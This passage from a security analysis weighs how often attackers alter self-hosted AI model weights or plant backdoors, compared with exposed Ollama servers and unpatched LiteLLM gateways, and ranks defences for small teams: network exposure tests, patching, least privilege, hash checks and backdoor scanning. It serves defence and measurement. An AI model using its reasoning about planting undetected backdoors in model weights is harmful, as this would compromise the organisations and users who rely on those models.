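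How strongly a lack of public reports suggests that attacks are rare depends almost entirely on how likely victims are to detect and disclose them, which nobody has measured. Suppose attackers had altered the models of 100 companies, and each company had a 2% chance of detecting and disclosing the attack. The chance of no public reports would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If each company had a 50% chance instead, the chance that even five attacks would all go unreported would be only about 3%.

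Owners would probably not notice if someone changed a few of a model's billions of weights. Many companies don't check a model's hash when they load it, and owners often miss much plainer signs, such as an unfamiliar model in a short list. Cornelißen notes that strangers had left some markers on open Ollama servers in June, and Rapid7 could still see them in the model lists five months later, in November.

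There is also good reason to think that altered weights really are rare. Most criminals want computing power, passwords or data, and an intruder who can write to a company's model storage can often get those directly. An attacker who plants a backdoor must wait for an input that triggers it and hope the company doesn't replace the model first. The attack makes more sense for attackers who want lasting access to a careful target, such as a government, and they are also the most likely to stay hidden.

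Altered weights are probably uncommon today, though that may change as companies give more agents permission to run commands. The main reason to think they are uncommon is that attackers seem to have little to gain from altering weights. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence.

### What a small team should do first

Based on the recorded attacks, companies should start with servers that strangers can reach, because attackers find them within hours and the remedy is simple. An engineer should test every known address from a network outside the company, because a server that looks closed in its settings may still be reachable. Cornelißen gives the example of Docker, the most common program for running containers. Docker's usual way of opening a port for Ollama makes the port reachable from other machines, and the traffic bypasses ufw, a common Linux firewall tool. The engineer should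 also replace any example keys.

The team should next patch gateways and inference software quickly, since attackers have exploited LiteLLM's flaws within days. It should then remove permissions and credentials that the model's container doesn't need. This limits the damage from any break-in, including one that starts with a backdoored model, so it is useful even if weights are altered far more often than the public record shows.

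Based on the evidence, checking files is a lower priority than these measures, but it takes so little work that a small team shouldn't postpone it for long. Refusing pickle files, pinning revisions and comparing hashes are mostly automatic once an engineer has set them up. Scanning weights for backdoors can wait, because it takes more effort, finds only some backdoors and addresses the attack with the least evidence of real use.

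The order is different for some companies. A company whose servers have never been reachable from outside has already dealt with the most common attack and should review permissions first. If its coding agents can reach valuable source code, or if it has reason to expect a patient, well-funded attacker, it should check the weights at every load from the beginning.

### Data that would change the order

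Mandatory incident reports would help most if they required companies to say how the intruder got in, which permissions the intruder used, whether any model file or prompt had changed, and how the company knew. The last item matters because "no change found" means little if the company never compared the hashes. Existing rules often depend on what happened to personal data. Cornelißen cites the European Union's 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches of personal data, but a company whose altered model gave bad advice without exposing anyone's data might have nothing to report under that rule.

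Checking model weights at load time would deserve about the same priority as patching if even one in 20 reported break-ins involved an altered model. If most reports instead involved engineers misusing valid accounts, limiting standing access should become a higher priority.

Repositories could publish figures on tampering without a legal requirement. Every month, Hugging Face could recompute the hashes of its most-downloaded models, compare them with hashes that the publishers keep elsewhere, and report how many it checked and how many differed. If it checked 10,000 models chosen at random from that group and found no unauthorised changes, it could be 95% confident that the rate in the group was below about 0.03%. This would measure only tampering after release.

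Scanning companies could make their totals comparable by counting servers on a single day, leaving out likely decoys and reporting separately how many answer a prompt without a password. They could also contact a random sample of owners. Even a few hundred replies would be enough to estimate how many servers belong to businesses and how many hold anything worth stealing.
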